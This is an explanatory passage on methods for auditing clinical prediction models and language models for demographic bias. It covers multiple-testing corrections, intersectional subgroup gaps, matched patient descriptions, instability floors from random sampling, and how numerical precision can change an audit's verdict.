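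Roy and colleagues' sample-size figures also need care. They write that 8,000 people per group are enough for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point gap, but their table lists a 73% chance for that number, and another column implies that about 1,000 would be enough. The formula above is easier to check.

Their test of the second explanation (looking at the wrong features) gave worse results. The procedure included a diagnostic that changed selected inputs and measured how much the predictions moved. With the right inputs and only one cause of disparity at a time, it identified the cause in all 144 test runs. In another 48 runs, the model was causing a disparity, but the researchers gave the procedure unrelated inputs. It reported no material disparity in 36 of those runs and wrongly attributed the disparity to the labels in the other 12. An auditor who controls for the wrong variables could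 make a similar mistake, and nothing in the output would reveal it.

### Too many comparisons

An audit can miss a real gap when a group is small, and it is more likely to find a false one when it runs many tests. If an auditor runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level and no gap is real, there is a 64% chance that at least one will be significant. Pfohl and colleagues' census analysis has six groups, three control variables and seven performance measures, or 126 results for each model. If every true difference were zero, about six of the 95% confidence intervals for each model would still exclude zero by chance.

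Roy and colleagues use the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false findings among significant results. The auditor ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$th p-value is at most $0.05 \times k/m$, where $m$ is the number of tests. The auditor then treats that result and every result with a smaller p-value as significant. With 240 tests, one for each combination of disease and characteristic, the smallest p-value would have to be below about 0.0002 to pass on its own.

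Corrections make it harder to detect real gaps, so testing every possible group is a poor strategy. SHIFT instead uses one part of the data for searching and another for testing, though this leaves fewer patients for the test. An auditor can also limit the formal tests to the few groups named in the audit plan. An auditor who wants to claim that no important gap exists can use a margin set in advance, as Anterior did.

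### Race and sex together in All of Us

Combining characteristics quickly creates small groups. In *FairLogue*, Souligne and Subbian (2026) present a toolkit for audits that combine characteristics and try it on data from All of Us, an American research programme that recruits many people from groups underrepresented in medical research. Their model predicted which patients would have glaucoma surgery within six months of diagnosis. The data covered 3,880 people, 726 of whom had surgery.

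| Group | People tested | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 170 | 66% | 39% |
| Black men | 130 | 72% | 43% |
| White women | 238 | 78% | 28% |
| White men | 247 | 45% | 32% |

The sensitivity gap was 8 points by race, 17 by sex and 33 between the highest and lowest of the four combined groups. Souligne and Subbian conclude that auditing one characteristic at a time can hide disparities, and it would here. But the largest gap between combined groups can never be smaller than the gap by race or sex alone. Sensitivity in all White patients, for example, is a weighted average of the figures for White women and White men, so one of those figures must be at least as high as the average and the other at least as low. Dividing patients into more groups will therefore usually widen the largest gap, even by chance alone.

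Chance is unlikely to explain the whole 33-point difference. If about 19% of each group had surgery, as in the full data, the test set included roughly 45 White women and 46 White men who had surgery, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 14 to 52 points. The real uncertainty may be greater because the test set may have contained copies of patients added to balance the outcomes. It had at least 835 records, more than the 20% of 3,880 that the study describes.

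The pattern also differs from the compounded disadvantage that the toolkit is designed to find. The model missed the most surgery cases in White men and raised the most false alarms in Black men. An auditor who reported only the largest gap would not learn which group fared worse.

In a second analysis, Souligne and Subbian shuffled the group labels 200 times to see how large the gaps would be if group membership made no difference. They estimated outcomes from patients' covariates rather than using only the recorded ones. The "u-values" were near zero, meaning that the estimated gaps were no larger than those from shuffled labels. Souligne and Subbian interpret this to mean that all groups have the same chance of a correct prediction after accounting for covariates.

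That conclusion is too strong. Souligne and Subbian themselves warn that u-values tend towards zero when group membership is only weakly related to the outcome, whether or not the model is fair. If the covariates don't identify which White men need surgery, outcomes estimated from them may hide the same missed cases.

The auditor could learn more from the recorded outcomes by weighting the other patients to match White men's predicted risks, then comparing sensitivity and the share who had surgery at each level of risk. If White men with low predictions had surgery more often than others with the same predictions, the model would be underestimating their need. If the shares were equal, the model's low sensitivity for White men would come from more of their cases being at low predicted risk, and the developers would need better predictors to find those cases.

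## Testing language models with matched patient descriptions

Reweighting fails when nobody in one group resembles the patients in the other. With a language model, an auditor can write a description of the missing patient. The auditor gives the model one case, such as sudden flank pain with blood in the urine, several times and changes only the words that state the patient's race, sex, income or other group. The symptoms, test results and hospital are the same each time, so differences in prevalence, testing or protocol cannot explain any difference between the answers.

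This design measures only how the model responds to the changed words. A real patient's group can also influence which tests they have had and how doctors write about them. Some edits also make the patient implausible. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) calls its demographic prefixes a stress test rather than a clean causal intervention, because a default age in the prefix can contradict the rest of the case.

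### Nine models and 1,000 emergency cases

In April 2025, Mahmud Omar and colleagues published an audit of nine language models in *Nature Medicine*. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), they gave each model 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 versions of the patient's background. They collected more than 1.7 million recommendations, or about six for each combination of model, case and background. TechTarget reports that half of the cases were real and half synthetic, and that one of the 32 versions was a control that gave no background. The researchers compared the answers with this control and with doctors' own recommendations, according to Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025).

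The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups. They also recommended CT and MRI scans more often for high-income patients. These patterns appeared in all nine models and remained after correction for multiple tests, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*.

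An unnecessary invasive procedure can injure a patient, so more care is not always better. The results therefore don't show that the models simply gave marginalised patients less care.

All nine models date from before April 2025, but a 2026 audit found a similar problem in OpenEvidence, a language model that draws on medical literature and that tens of thousands of American doctors use every day. *Asymmetric sociodemographic disparity in evidence-grounded clinical AI* applied the same benchmark, using 100 cases and 20 descriptions. OpenEvidence's advice on triage, tests and treatment was consistent across descriptions. But it recommended mental health screening in 78% to 87% of responses about homeless patients and 47% of those about Black transgender women, compared with 9% when the case gave no background.

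### When the answer should change

A model is sometimes right to give different answers for matched patients. Suppose a disease affects 1% of younger patients and 8% of older ones, and two patients, one from each group, have the same symptoms, which multiply the odds of disease by five. The risk is then about 5% for the younger patient and 30% for the older one. If doctors order a test when the risk is above 10%, a model that gave both patients the same advice would be wrong about one of them. Sex can also matter, because abdominal pain may call for a pregnancy test in a woman but not in a man.

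The grading instructions of *HealMed* (2026), a multilingual medical benchmark, penalize both stereotypes and advice that is unsafe for a patient's age, sex or pregnancy status.

Researchers need an outside standard, such as a guideline, to tell a justified change in a model's answer from a stereotype. In *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*, Tessler, Omar and colleagues (2026) based 100 emergency cases on established diagnostic frameworks. They gave twelve models a neutral version of each case and versions with 33 descriptors, ten times each. Because the frameworks indicate what each case requires, an auditor can check whether a descriptor moved the answer towards or away from recommended care.

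Clinicians can also judge the answers, but they may share the bias the audit is meant to detect. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, cite a study in which half of the White medical students and residents sampled held false beliefs about biological differences between Black and White people. Those who held these beliefs rated a Black patient's pain lower. A panel of clinicians with these beliefs might approve weaker pain relief for Black patients.

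Prevalence data are most useful when a model invents patients, for instance to teach medical students. An auditor can compare each group's share of the invented cases with its share of real patients who have the disease. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models and found that Baichuan underrepresented ethnic minorities in its teaching cases more than Qwen and Ernie did.

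But prevalence justifies only decisions that depend on the probability of a disease. Homeless people have more mental illness on average, which could support some extra mental health screening but cannot justify weaker pain relief for a broken leg. Even for screening, a rise from 9% to about 80% across a mix of emergency cases looks more like a reaction to the word "homeless" than an estimate of each patient's risk.

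### FairMedAgent and its range of acceptable actions

*Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents FairMedAgent, a tool for auditing language models that make several clinical decisions in a row. The model judges how urgent a case is, orders tests and receives results that don't depend on the patient's group. It then decides on admission and intensive care, prescribes pain relief and arranges follow-up.

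For some combinations of patient characteristic and decision, the researchers specified in advance which direction of difference is clinically defensible. For patients with limited English, they accepted more referrals and earlier follow-up, but not fewer referrals. They accepted no differences in pain relief or urgency based on insurance. They also made no exception for age in either direction, because hospitals underestimate the urgency of older patients' conditions but also treat some people too aggressively at the end of life. The researchers made these choices themselves, and no clinical panel has approved them.

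FairMedAgent also defines a range of acceptable actions for each task. If either a simple painkiller or a weak opioid would be reasonable, a model makes no clinical error by choosing either one, but choosing the weaker drug whenever the patient is Black would still be unfair. The within-range flip rate measures how often the action changes among pairs in which both actions are acceptable.

The within-range flip rate can miss the most harmful changes. Suppose that changing the patient's race in 100 cases leaves 70 actions the same, changes 10 within the acceptable range and pushes 20 below it. The rate is 10 out of 80, or 12.5%, because it excludes the 20 that fell below the range. FairMedAgent therefore also includes measures that cover every pair.

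Nobody has yet calculated a within-range result, because the software requires approved ranges and the current ones are only drafts. The drafts come from published rules, and the one clinician who reviewed them was a geriatrician working partly outside her specialty. Bellibatlu and colleagues do not treat her review as approval.

### How often answers change for no reason

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Bellibatlu and colleagues call the rate at which this happens the instability floor. They ran 16 synthetic cases repeatedly without changing them and compared every pair of runs on six yes-or-no decisions.

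| Model | Share of pairs that differed | 95% interval | Least stable decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 2.5% | 0.4–5.5% | Caution about controlled drugs |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 6.7% | 3.7–9.6% | Caution about controlled drugs |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.7% | 5.6–11.7% | Caution about controlled drugs |
| Mistral 7B | 9.5% | 6.8–12.6% | High urgency |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.5% | 18.1–24.8% | High urgency |
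| Phi-3 Mini | 23.7% | 19.4–28.4% | Referral |

The researchers could not verify the names of the two Claude models, which come from the software that called the models. In Claude Haiku 4.5, the floor ranged from 2.2% for intensive care to 17.9% for caution about controlled drugs. The prompt gave no criteria for such caution, so a vague question may explain part of that instability.

These figures make many earlier audits hard to interpret. Young and Matthews had found that changing a patient's gender altered between 9.9% and 43.8% of triage decisions in five proprietary models. Without a floor for the same models and decisions, nobody can tell how many of those changes were due to gender.

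Omar and colleagues repeated 100 cases five times and found no significant difference between the runs. But a model could recommend a scan for 20 of the 100 cases in one run and for 20 other cases in the next, and the totals would match although 40 answers had changed. Random changes like these tend to cancel out over 1,000 cases, so they are unlikely to explain a sixfold difference.

FairMedAgent has three control arms. One repeats the description exactly, one adds an irrelevant detail (eye colour), and one uses an invented nationality to test whether rare words alone change the model's answer. The researchers consider a disparity credible only if it exceeds the largest change in these controls.

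A small pilot shows why the controls matter. It tested six decisions for each of four cases. Changing the description from a privately insured White man to a Black woman on Medicaid altered 6 of the 24 decisions, while repeating the original description altered 5. The eye colour and invented nationality controls altered 2 and 1, respectively. The researchers do not claim to have found a disparity. The pilot was also flawed because they had reworded the prescribing prompt for the original description but not for the others.

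Setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero stopped three of the four models that the researchers ran on their own computer from giving different answers to the same prompt. A model on a commercial server still did so in 2.3% of pairs. An audit at temperature zero also tests a different system from one that hospitals run at a higher temperature.

### Why the direction of a change matters

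Even a flip rate equal to the floor does not show that a model is fair. If $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the chances of an action under two descriptions, and the floor for each is $f = 2p(1-p)$, then

$$\text{expected flip rate} = \frac{f_0 + f_1}{2} + (p_1 - p_0)^2.$$

Suppose a model offers an opioid to 40% of White patients and 30% of Black patients with the same case. The floors are 48% and 42%, averaging 45%, and the expected flip rate is 46%. A ten-point disparity in treatment therefore adds only one point to the flip rate.

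Comparing the flip rate with only one group's floor can hide the disparity entirely. If the two groups' chances are 70% and 80%, the flip rate is 38%, which is below the first group's floor of 42%.

Signed measures keep the direction of each change. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026), "stable housing" and "homelessness" each changed about 18% of one model's answers, but mostly in opposite directions. A count of changes would make the two phrases look equivalent.

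Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend McNemar's test, which compares how many cases changed in each direction. In their simulations, it detected a uniform ten-point shift 44% of the time with 100 cases and 94% of the time with 300. When half the cases shifted up and half down, it detected a difference only 5% of the time, even with 300 cases. An auditor who suspects opposite effects, such as too much intensive care for some older patients and too little for others, needs to test each group separately or repeat each case many times.

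Signed measures still compare one group with another. If either a weak or a strong opioid were acceptable for a broken thigh bone and a model gave every patient the weak one, the measures would show no difference between groups. Bellibatlu and colleagues acknowledge that their within-range measure cannot detect undertreatment that affects all groups equally, because its ranges come from the same health care system whose disparities they want to study. Detecting it would require data on patients' outcomes, as it would for any test of agreement with a guideline.

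### Pain treatment in 2026 models

Young and Matthews audited 17 models in November 2026, using repeated runs and signed differences. They varied the patient's race and sex in six cases of their own and 50 that a clinician had written for an earlier benchmark, Q-Pain. Some versions stated the patient's group, and others implied it through a name. They tested 24 configurations, counting different settings of the same model separately, and analysed 58,080 responses.

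The table gives results for some of the models on the Q-Pain cases that state the patient's group. The last column compares each group's pain rating, on a scale from 0 to 10, with the rating for a White man.

| Model | High opioid dose for a White man | Largest difference in pain rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 26% | +0.05 (Hispanic women) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33% | −0.07 (Asian women) |
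| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | −0.09 (White women) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reasoning off | 11% | +0.15 (Black men) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 93% | −0.02 (Black women) |
| Beam 501B | 48% | +0.17 (Black women) |

None of the 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction across the whole study. Six were significant after correction within a single model, and all six favoured Black patients, the opposite of the disparity in human care. The results also differ from those for the much older GPT-2 and GPT-3, in which Q-Pain found treatment differences by race and gender. A later audit of GPT-4 and Gemini with 40 real cases found no effect of race or sex on pain ratings or opioid recommendations.

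The evidence for equal pain ratings is strong, but the evidence for equal opioid offers is weaker. With its reasoning mode on, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash offered opioids to Black men 10 percentage points more often than to White men (95% confidence interval 4 to 18 points), a difference that would matter to patients if real. Nine of the 17 configurations that answered the Q-Pain cases offered White men an opioid at least 95% of the time, so they could hardly have offered opioids more often to another group. The panel did not include the largest models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

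Two problems in the smaller set of cases show how an audit's wording can create or hide a result. In a pilot, the cases included the patient's own pain rating, and the models repeated that number in 61% to 100% of responses. This left little room for bias to appear, so the researchers removed the number. In the main study, Gemma 3 12B seemed to rate pain slightly lower for White men than for every other group, but nearly all of the difference came from one of the two White male names, Greg Baker. If the researchers had used only that name, they might have mistaken an effect of the name for an effect of race.

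The Q-Pain audit found much larger differences between configurations than between patients. Gemma 3 12B recommended the high dose for White men 6% of the time when it ran locally with 4-bit weights and 31% of the time on a commercial service with 16-bit weights. The software and prompt format also differed, so the number of bits may not be the cause. Whatever the cause, a hospital could not assume that an audit of one version applied to the other.

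### Numerical settings and the audit's verdict

Computers store numbers with limited precision, and companies often reduce that precision to run language models faster and more cheaply. *Same Model, Different People* (Zhang and Chu, November 2026) tested whether lower precision can change a fairness audit's result. The study used real records rather than matched descriptions, but the same issue affects both designs.

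The clearest example is Mistral Small 3.2, a 24-billion-parameter model that predicted from census records whether people had a job. The audit allowed gaps of at most 5 percentage points between men and women.

| | 32-bit reference | 8-bit service |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people predicted to have a job | 45% | 54% |
| Gap in that share between men and women | 5.7 points (fail) | 4.2 points (pass) |
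| Equalized odds gap | 5.2 points (fail) | 3.9 points (pass) |

The 8-bit version passed both tests, but it was not clearly fairer. When Zhang and Chu made both versions select the same number of people, the 8-bit version failed the first test with a gap of 5.4 points. The reference results were also close enough to 5 points that a different sample of people might have changed the outcome.

Changing only the arithmetic, without changing the model's stored weights, had much less effect. On one graphics processor, it changed 41 of 204,204 decisions by a smaller model, Qwen3 4B, and none of the verdicts under the planned tests. The 8-bit service also rounded the weights and used different software, so Zhang and Chu attribute its results to the whole configuration.

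In a hospital, such changes could determine who gets help. The 8-bit service changed 822 of Qwen3 4B's 19,938 decisions about which patients were at high risk of readmission. Many of these changes came from a shift in the number of patients flagged. When each version flagged the 10% of patients it ranked highest, 232 patients were replaced by 232 others. The model ranked patients only slightly better than chance, so this example is weak evidence of how a good risk score would be affected.

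Zhang and Chu propose that the auditor list the acceptable configurations before seeing any results, run each at least twice and publish the range of gaps. Otherwise, a company could try several configurations and report only the one that passed. For a matched-description audit, the list should include the precision, the temperature, the reasoning mode and the exact prompt that the hospital will use.

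### What patient records add

A model can pass a matched-description audit and still miss disease more often in one group. Suppose it finds 90% of heart attacks with typical symptoms and 50% of those without, whatever the patient's stated sex. If 80% of men's heart attacks and 50% of women's have typical symptoms, its sensitivity is 82% in men and 70% in women. Changing "man" to "woman" in a description makes no difference, so the matched audit finds no gap. An audit of patient records would find the 12-point gap if doctors had diagnosed the heart attacks.

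Patient records can also show how a model responds to clues that a one-line description leaves out, such as an address, a dialect or a doctor's disparaging remark. But only matched descriptions rule out differences in illness, testing and treatment by design. An auditor can also write more of them when the records include too few patients from a group.

The two methods work well together. An auditor can take real notes, change the stated group and check whether the model's answer changes. What later happened to the patient shows whether the original answer was right. The combined method is less reliable for characteristics that change the expected outcome, because nobody knows what would have happened to the patient described in the edited note.

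Young and Matthews describe a 2026 triage audit by Jarrett and colleagues that also used patient outcomes. Mentioning homelessness, substance use or psychiatric history led to harmful changes in which patients the models prioritized, while mentioning race, language or insurance did not. An audit that varied only race would have missed these harmful changes.
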